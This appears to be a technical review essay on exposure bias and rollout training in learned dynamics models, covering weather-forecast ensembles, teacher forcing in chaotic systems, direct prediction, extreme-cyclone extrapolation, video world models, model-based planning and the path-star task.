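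As training rollouts get longer, the blurring they cause eventually outweighs their benefit. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that longer training rollouts improved forecasts several days ahead but made six-hour forecasts slightly worse. Adding more than seven or eight steps to the training rollout no longer improved the long-range forecasts, apparently because they had become too smooth. In *ChaosBench* (2024), training on five steps instead of one lowered the squared error of long forecasts but worsened some scores that measure physical realism.

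### Training ensembles

Many recent models reduce blurring by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, and training it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts $x^1$ and $x^2$ of a quantity whose true value is $y$, the version that Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, use is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x^1-y|+|x^2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x^1-x^2|,$$

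and lower is better. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other.

Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A model that always forecasts 5 has an expected squared error of 25, while one that draws 0 or 10 at random has an expected squared error of 50, so squared error favors the constant forecast of 5. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is also better, favors the second model, which forecasts values that can actually occur. Its expected CRPS is 2.5, compared with 5 for the first model.

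CRPS does not completely solve the problem. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports that forecasts of rain and air pressure kept improving as training rollouts grew to six steps, but forecasts of near-ground temperature were best at five steps and those of wind speed at three. For some variables, the ensemble members became alike faster than their errors shrank, so the forecasts became overconfident.

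Weather models from 2025 and 2026 still mostly start with one-step training and add short rollouts afterwards, but the details vary widely:

- FGN, the Google DeepMind model that Alet and colleagues describe, trains on up to 8 six-hour steps with gradients through the whole rollout. They call this stage "helpful, but not essential".
- *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) also goes up to 8 steps. It uses as many as 150,000 one-step updates and then only 1,000 at each rollout length.
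- *Learning to Advect* (2026) follows 260,000 one-step updates with rollouts of 2 to 12 steps, still with full gradients, and lowers the learning rate to protect its short-range accuracy. *Otter Weather* (2026) also extends its rollouts to three days.
- *Tyche* (2026) gradually lengthens its rollouts but applies CRPS only to the final state.
- *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) trains on just two successive steps.

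None of these training rollouts is longer than GraphCast's, although FGN, for example, forecasts 15 days ahead. FGN's results without rollout training suggest that exposure bias is a modest problem for a good ensemble model at that range, but they don't show how such a model would behave in a simulation lasting years.

### Exploding gradients in chaotic systems

If a model has to learn a system's long-term behavior, training on very long rollouts may seem the obvious solution. In a chaotic system this fails. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of an early state on a later one is a product of Jacobians:

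$$\frac{\partial \hat x_{T}}{\partial \hat x_0}=J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2}\cdots J_0$$

The same matrices carry errors forward, so if a model reproduces the chaos, its gradients must grow at the same average rate as its errors, a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent per step. With the earlier Lyapunov time of 57 steps, the gradient grows by a factor of about 40 million over 1,000 steps. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz proved in 2022 that gradients always diverge in recurrent networks with chaotic dynamics, so a better architecture cannot avoid the problem without losing the chaos.

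The forecast error stays bounded because both the forecast and the truth remain within the system's normal range. A bounded loss with very large gradients must rise and fall steeply over tiny changes in the parameters, so a gradient step of any practical size is nearly useless. Clipping large gradients prevents numerical overflow, but the direction of the clipped gradient is still a poor guide to reducing the loss.

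Sparse teacher forcing solves this by replacing the model's state with the true one at regular intervals. As Teutsch and Mäder describe it, the interval is

$$\tau=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},$$

the time in which a small error doubles. In the example, $\tau$ is about 40 steps. The replacement also cuts the chain of gradients, so they typically only double before starting afresh. The model still practices on its own predictions between replacements, unlike in ordinary teacher forcing, where the interval is one step.

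Generalized teacher forcing, which Hess and colleagues applied to chaotic systems in 2023, makes a small correction at every step instead. The next input is a blend of the predicted state and the true one:

$$\tilde x_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat x_t+\alpha\,x_t$$

Each step then multiplies the gradient by $1-\alpha$ as well as by the Jacobian. Choosing $\alpha=1-e^{-\lambda}$ cancels the average growth. With a Lyapunov time of 57 steps, $\alpha$ is only 0.017, so more than 98 percent of the input is still the model's own prediction. A larger $\alpha$ would be safer when growth varies from step to step, but it would bring training closer to ordinary teacher forcing.

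Teutsch and Mäder tried sparse teacher forcing on six chaotic systems. It reduced the error by 26 to 35 percent on three systems and increased it by 7 to 236 percent on the other three, compared with the better of pure teacher forcing and pure training on the model's own predictions. This was a weak test because the training rollouts lasted only one Lyapunov time. Gradients should grow by a factor of just 2.7 over that time, and each rollout was long enough for only one replacement.

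### Which order to train in

For chaotic time series, Teutsch and Mäder found that scheduled sampling worked better in reverse, starting with the model's own predictions and moving toward true inputs. Their recurrent networks received 150 true values and then forecast one Lyapunov time ahead. The table gives the average forecast error as a percentage of the data's standard deviation for five of the six systems. For the last two columns, the training program chose at random between true and predicted inputs, with a probability that changed linearly during training.

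| System | Only true inputs | Only the model's own | True inputs first (scheduled sampling) | The model's own first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 34.5 | 3.42 | 5.08 | 0.93 |
| Rössler | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Hyper-Rössler | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Lorenz | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lorenz 96 | 3.81 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 1.68 |

On the sixth system, Mackey-Glass, starting training with the model's own predictions as inputs reduced the error by 73 percent compared with the better of the first two methods. The advantage also lasted beyond the training horizon. For the Thomas system, forecasts stayed accurate for 4.0 Lyapunov times, compared with 2.0 for a network trained only on its own predictions.

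The usual account of exposure bias does not easily explain this result, because the best networks finished training with pure teacher forcing, which should have brought the mismatch back. Teutsch and Mäder observed that training with scheduled sampling often ended early because the validation error stopped improving, while the reverse order allowed longer and more successful training. Perhaps the early rollouts lead the network to a solution with stable dynamics, and later teacher forcing makes it more precise without losing that stability.

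For the Thomas system, the reversed schedule still had about half the error of the best standard method after the same number of passes through the data, so longer training does not explain the whole gain. But Teutsch and Mäder tried ten schedule lengths and reported the best for each system, while the two standard methods had no such setting to tune. The gain was also smaller on real measurements from a laser, at 6 percent for 20-step forecasts and 26 percent for 200-step forecasts.

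Another experiment tested whether exposure bias comes only from a shortage of training data, as Schmidt's view that it is poor generalization might suggest. On the Thomas system, more data improved the results of both teacher forcing and training on the model's own predictions, but the relative gap between them stayed about the same.

### Predicting distant steps directly

A forecaster can avoid feedback by training a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. The predictor for step 10 takes only observed values as input, so it has no exposure bias. However, it must learn the combined effect of ten steps from data, while a one-step model learns only the rule for a single step.

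*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for linear systems with random disturbances. It compares a one-step model, the same kind of model with unrolled training, and direct predictors. When the current observation contains the system's full state, which is what "well specified" means here, and the dataset is large, the one-step model is the most accurate, followed by unrolled training and then direct prediction, though ties are possible.

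For a single number that follows $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise}$, their formulas give the avoidable squared error at step $k$ with $N$ training examples, in units of the noise variance:

$$\text{one-step model: }\frac{k^2a^{2(k-1)}}{N},\qquad \text{direct: }\frac1N\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}(2m+1)\,a^{2m}$$

The table gives these errors at step 10, multiplied by $N$.

| Factor per step ($a$) | One-step model | Direct prediction |
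|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 88 |

With $a=0.5$, the current value is almost no help in predicting the value ten steps later. A one-step model captures this even if its estimate of $a$ is only roughly correct, because a number near 0.5 raised to the tenth power is close to zero. The direct predictor has to learn it from noisy examples. The one-step model's advantage disappears as $a$ approaches 1 in this simple case, but it can persist in systems with several variables.

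Unrolled training ranks second because its loss includes the random disturbances of all $K$ steps, which make the rule harder to estimate. The theory covers only linear models, for which enough one-step data determines the predictions everywhere. A neural network can fit the recorded states well and still predict poorly just outside them, which may explain why two networks in the battery study diverged without unrolled training.

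The ranking reverses if the observations omit relevant information. Suppose that a hidden temperature anomaly shrinks by 5 percent per hour, and that 20 percent of the variance in the thermometer's readings is measurement error. For a reading 10 °C above normal, the best estimate of the true anomaly is 8 °C, and the best forecast ten hours ahead is about 4.8 °C. A one-step model that receives only the latest reading learns to multiply it by 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. After ten steps, it forecasts an anomaly of about 0.6 °C because it has corrected for the measurement error ten times instead of once.

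More data would not help, because 0.76 is the correct one-step answer for those inputs. Somalwar and colleagues prove that in such cases direct prediction has the lowest remaining error, the one-step model has the highest, and unrolled training is again in between. They also found both rankings in a small nonlinear test. Unrolled training is therefore a reasonable compromise when it is unclear whether the model receives enough information.

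Giving the one-step model more past observations can also help, because it can then estimate the hidden state. The analysis gives every predictor only the latest observation, so it probably exaggerates the advantage of direct prediction over models that use a longer history.

Direct prediction has practical drawbacks too. It needs either many models or one model with many outputs, and separately trained forecasts may not fit together as a possible sequence. Koesdwiady and Karray's traffic experiment gives one comparison, with errors averaged over eight steps and traffic scaled from 0 to 1:

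| Method | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, run repeatedly | 0.0101 | 0.0781 |
| DaD | 0.0092 | 0.0627 |
| DaD with step number | 0.0078 | 0.0563 |
| Direct, eight separate networks | 0.0090 | 0.0715 |
| Direct, also using the forecasts for earlier steps | 0.0082 | 0.0674 |

Direct prediction beat the plain one-step model. The theory implies this result for traffic, because a road sensor records only part of what determines future flow. But DaD with the step number did even better, and it used a single network.

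### What each method assumes about the data

Noise injection needs only pairs of successive states. The pairs can come from unconnected moments, so it is the only one of these remedies that works without continuous records. The designer must be able to choose noise of about the right size and shape.

DaD and the pushforward trick need continuous records with a fixed time step, and they assume that the recorded next state is still a sensible target after the model has drifted. That assumption holds for small errors in a predictable system, but fails once chaos or random disturbances have carried the forecast so far from the record that no realistic model could return to it in one step.

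Unrolled training needs unbroken records at least $K$ steps long. With squared error, it also assumes that the future is largely predictable over those steps, because otherwise the loss favors blurred forecasts. Training an ensemble with CRPS relaxes this assumption but requires several rollouts per example.

Sparse and generalized teacher forcing need the true state to reset or correct the model. If the measurements cover only some of the variables, another method must first estimate the rest. Sparse teacher forcing also needs an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, which is hard to obtain from short or noisy records.

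Direct prediction can cope with missing variables, but it needs enough examples at every horizon. Ten years of daily data contain about 3,650 one-day examples but only about 120 separate 30-day periods. Overlapping periods provide more examples, but they share most of their weather, so each adds much less information than a separate period would.

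## Whether learned dynamics carry over to new conditions and tasks

What a model learns from recorded sequences could carry over to longer rollouts, conditions missing from the training data, planning, or questions about the law behind the data. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If it fails even when given the true history, exposure bias can't be the reason, and the cause is more likely to be missing data or the training objective.

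### Longer rollouts

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models trained on simulated clips, always with true frames as the history. In the tests, each model generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, using the last two seconds of its own output as the history for each new window.

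Rollouts are hard in this task because a hanging lamp loses its swing slowly, so a small error in its position or speed at the end of one window lasts for the rest of the clip. Even so, the most accurate model, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 mm, less than one pixel, on 400 unseen cases.

The error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows. Using true frames as the history removed 61 to 76 percent of the horizontal error after the first two seconds, so most of that error carried over from earlier windows. But each window added only about as much new error as it did with a true history.

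Li and colleagues also took a lamp's swing generated by a model, redrew it as clean frames, and used those as the history. The error hardly changed, so flawed images were not the problem. They recommend training on the model's own rollouts, but I doubt this would teach a model to correct such errors, because nothing in the frames shows that the lamp is slightly late. Rollout training might still help by making new errors smaller.

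Other systems give mixed results. The battery networks stayed stable far beyond their training horizon, but several weather models did not. Language models now complete much longer tasks, although they may also have been trained on longer ones.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones.

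The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on strong cyclones forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, and the control models did as well as those trained on the full record. For models trained without strong cyclones, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

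Those forecasts started from the true weather, so exposure bias does not explain the failure. The control also rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. The models lacked examples of strong cyclones. They scored about the same as the other models on global weather, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

Training on strong cyclones from other regions helped if those storms worked in the same way. Some models trained on data that left out strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They did much better in that region than models trained on no strong cyclones at all. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as models trained on the full record. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can fall just as low. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing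 water vapor, and their winds have a different relationship to pressure.

The same kind of transfer may explain a successful forecast of extreme rain around Dubai. In April 2024, an area there received 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere during the training period.

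To find out whether those storms mattered, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data that capped the storms' rain at 30 mm. The new model still forecast the right winds and pressures for Dubai, but only slightly more than 30 mm of rain. This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate from lighter rain, because the altered data falsely showed that rain in such storms stops at 30 mm. The cyclone experiment is a fairer test of extrapolation because it removed the strong storms without changing the others.

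Models can underpredict even storms within the range of their training data. For the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023, GraphCast forecast peaks of 30 to 60 mm, while the observed peaks were at least 90 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. One reason is probably that such storms are rare. Another is the training objective, because a squared-error loss over several days favors blurred forecasts. FuXi, part of which was trained on rollouts of up to 13 days, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. If the long rollouts caused part of this weakness, then training on them, which is a remedy for exposure bias, made extremes harder to forecast.

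Newer models do well on cyclones that are rare but not absent from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's FGN with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather center ECMWF. For about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. The path is usually easier to learn than the peak winds because it depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are similar in ordinary weather.

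Unusual cyclone paths are still a problem, at least for older AI weather models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat conventional models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found a similar weakness in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

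Better data can reduce the errors in intensity. WeatherNext Cyclones, the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were about as accurate as forecasts made a day or more later by leading operational models.

### New motions in video

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simulated objects that moved and collided in two dimensions. The models predicted motion almost perfectly under conditions like those in training. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar conditions, but the models failed outside the training range, where they tended to imitate the closest training example. Closeness depended most on color, then on size, velocity and shape, even though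 color has no effect on how an object moves.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video models capture regularities that go along with physical behavior but do not enforce physical laws.

The pendulum experiments are more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, outside the training clips' range of effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m. Because a longer pendulum swings more slowly, they could calculate the pendulum's apparent length from each generated swing. Wan's median error was at most 6.3 percent, while imitating the nearest training length would have given an error of 14 to 17 percent. In scenes with two or three objects, each one swung at its own speed, although every training clip had shown a single object.

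Broad pretraining seems to be a large part of the reason. Two networks trained on the lamp clips without a pretrained video generator had about half of Wan's error on validation cases similar to the training clips. But their swings extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan, and they merged three objects into one. The failures that Kang and colleagues saw may therefore be due more to narrow training data than to video prediction as a method. This is a guess, because the two studies used different motions and models.

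### Choosing actions with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of how its actions change the world, then uses the model to choose actions. The program trains the model to predict accurately but uses it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that better one-step predictions did not always come with better control. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few situations that decide the task, or wrong in many situations that never arise during the task.

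Optimization makes the first case worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where a good model makes mistakes, because a mistake can make a bad action look rewarding. They train the model and the policy on one shared objective. This method matched earlier ones overall and did better on some tasks that need a lot of exploration.

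You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, turn the problem into a theorem. Their planner compares possible plans by simulating each one in a latent world model, which compresses observations into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted distance from the goal at the end of plan $u$, and $D(u)$ the true distance. If the planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted distance, and $u^*$ is the best plan in reality, then

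$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*)\;\le\;2\,\sup_u\big|\hat D(u)-D(u)\big|.$$

To prove this, let $g$ be the largest error on the right. The true distance $D(\hat u)$ is at most $\hat D(\hat u)+g$. Because the planner chose $\hat u$ over $u^*$, $\hat D(\hat u)\le\hat D(u^*)$. Since $\hat D(u^*)$ is at most $D(u^*)+g$, the true distance for $\hat u$ is at most $D(u^*)+2g$.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a plan following a familiar route will end 3 m from the goal. It predicts that a second plan, which goes through unfamiliar states, will end 1 m away, but that plan ends 6 m away. The planner picks the second plan and ends 3 m farther from the goal than it would have with the first, even though a test on recorded routes would have found no error.

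This theorem requires only that the planner really finds the plan with the lowest prediction. To say more about the size of the errors, You and colleagues assume that the latent model is linear, with a matrix $\hat A$ that carries the state forward. They also assume that its one-step error is at most $\delta_0+Lr$ at distance $r$ from the states in the data. For plans of $H$ steps, this gives

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*)\;\le\;2\,G_H\,(\delta_0+L\,r_{\max}),\qquad G_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\|\hat A^i\|,$$

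where $r_{\max}$ is the furthest that any plan strays from the data. With $G_H=5$, $\delta_0=0.01$, $L=0.5$ and $r_{\max}=0.2$, the bound is 1.1, and errors on familiar states account for only 0.1 of it. Training on recorded trajectories reduces $\delta_0$ but guarantees nothing about $L$.

You and colleagues conclude from this that rollout training, which reduces exposure bias on familiar trajectories, doesn't change planning success. I don't think this follows. The theory shows that such training can't guarantee an improvement, not that it won't produce one. Rollout training also uses states the model has predicted, and a planner may visit some of them.

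The argument also treats only underestimated distances as harmful, but a planner can miss the best plan when the model overestimates how far from the goal that plan would end. If two plans would end 1 m and 2 m from the goal and the model predicts 3 m and 2 m, the planner chooses the worse one.

Their own experiments gave mixed results. They trained models on either single steps or rollouts, using the same six-step stretches of data, and then used them to guide a planner in two simulated tasks. The table gives success rates for three training runs of each kind.

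| Task | Single steps (%) | Mean | Rollouts (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (finding a way between rooms) | 90, 86, 88 | 88.0 | 86, 90, 90 | 88.7 |
| PushT (pushing an object into place) | 84, 78, 92 | 84.7 | 92, 90, 92 | 91.3 |

Rollout training made almost no difference in TwoRoom, but average success in PushT rose by 6.6 points. Part of that gain comes from one weak run with single-step training, and three runs are too few to show whether the gain is real. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that success stays the same.

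The claim that prediction error is a poor guide to success has better support. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. It was 0.62 for a score that measured how well the model's rollouts matched reality in states the planner could reach. However, the three single-step models for PushT had nearly equal losses, so the comparison shows that models with the same loss can differ in success. It does not show that a much lower loss would be useless. Choosing models by the second score also worked no better than testing them on the task.

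Adding a term to the loss on recorded data did help. You et al. trained the latent state so that a linear formula could recover the observed state from it, and success rates rose by 1.2 to 7.8 percentage points on four tasks. The gain was largest where the original model had the most room to improve. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs.

The planner's difficulty overlaps with exposure bias but has a different source. The planner encounters unfamiliar states mainly because it considers actions that nobody recorded, and those states would be unfamiliar even if every earlier prediction were correct. Recorded demonstrations seldom include the results of bad actions, so the problem is largely missing data. The training objective makes it worse by averaging errors over recorded states instead of the states that affect the planner's choice. You et al. suggest collecting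 data on the missing states or penalizing plans that go far from the data.

An agent that keeps acting and retraining on the results collects much of the missing data along the way. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable when an agent learns a single task this way, but critical when the environment changes.

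### A planning task that teacher forcing fails to teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which teacher forcing fails before any error can spread. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Suppose the links, in random order, are 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 5→1, 7→3 and 1→8, the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

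The path is easy to find by working backward from 8, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5. But during teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier points as input, so it only has to find the link that starts with 5 to predict the 1, and the link that starts with 1 to predict the 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

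The cheat does not work for the first choice, between 3 and 5, which requires knowing the whole path. Once the model has learned to look up the other points, only this token still trains it to plan. Learning from it is hard, because getting all but one step of the path right still gives a random answer. A search for the right five operations, with 10 candidates for each, has 100,000 possible combinations and no signal when one is nearly right.

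Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on up to 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random, with about 50 percent accuracy for two paths and 20 percent for five. When given a random first point, the models nearly always followed the path from there to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

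Teacher forcing causes this failure by revealing answers during training. The loss is still lowest for a model that solves the task, but the model first learns to look up the revealed answers, which leaves too little signal for it to learn the solution. More data would not remove this lookup. Exposure bias can't explain the failure, because the model goes wrong on its first choice, before it has generated anything that could mislead it.

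Two changes to the training support this explanation:

- Teacherless training replaces the answer in the input with meaningless placeholders, so the model must predict several tokens ahead from the graph alone. On some of the easier graphs, this solved the task. The model learned the points nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backward. On most graphs, though, it could not even fit the training data.
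- Reversing the answer makes the model start from the goal, so that every step is a simple lookup. This worked much better, even for models without pretraining, but someone has to know in advance which order is easy.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the success of teacherless training as inconsistent but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing is at fault. It also notes that the task becomes trivial for a model that can look ahead to the end of the path.

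It is uncertain how far the result extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that novels pose a similar problem, because an author may plan the backstory before writing the conflict that comes first in the text. The models in these experiments were small and had to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing could avoid the difficulty by first listing the path backward from the goal and then copying it in the right order, but it would have to learn to do this from examples or from rewards for correct answers.

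### Recovering the law behind the data

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a sequence model trained to predict orbits also learns such a law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on sequences of positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

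They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out which law the predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

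The orbits contain very little information about a planet's own mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. This gave the comparison model an advantage, and it could explain errors in the size of the forces. But a model that had learned the law and lacked only the mass should still have predicted forces that fall off as the inverse square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form.

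The transformer received true trajectories in this test, so exposure bias is not involved. The training objective explains the result better, because a model can predict the next position without calculating a force, as Kepler did with ellipses.

In a similar test with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The models had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. Models whose answers depended more on the actual board also learned new tasks about it better.

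Building in some physics can change the outcome. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is still unclear why the transformer failed, and looks for the reason in the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some patterns over others.

The video models reproduced a law much better, although the test was easier in one respect. Li and colleagues checked whether the generated motion obeyed the law and never asked for a new quantity such as a force. They looked at a subtle effect, that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

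$$T(\theta_0)=T_n\Big(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\Big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the widest angle of the swing in radians, and $T_n$ is the time a very small swing takes. Widening the swing from 10 to 60 degrees makes it take 7.1 percent longer. In the training clips, this correction accounted for 0.74 percent of the squared displacement, so a model could have left it out with little effect on its loss.

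Five of the six models reproduced the effect after two seconds of true swinging. To check that the models had not copied the timing from those two seconds, Li and colleagues replaced the true swinging with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width, and the effect shrank only slightly.

Given a single picture of the lamp held at an angle, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four sets of runs. Another model, Hunyuan, left the lamp motionless at 60 degrees, although it had passed the test with a longer history. Hunyuan could continue a swing correctly but couldn't start one from an unfamiliar position, so it failed to infer the starting state from a picture, which shows position but not speed. The likely cause is missing data, since the lamp had always started at rest and hanging straight down in training.

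A true history did not fix every failure. One version of Wan was also trained on videos of a block that rocks and strikes the floor. Each real impact slows the block abruptly, but in the generated videos the drop in speed was only 31 percent of the correct amount. With true frames as the history, the drop was still less than half the correct amount. Impacts are brief and contribute little to the loss, which may be why the model learned them less well than the pendulum's swing.
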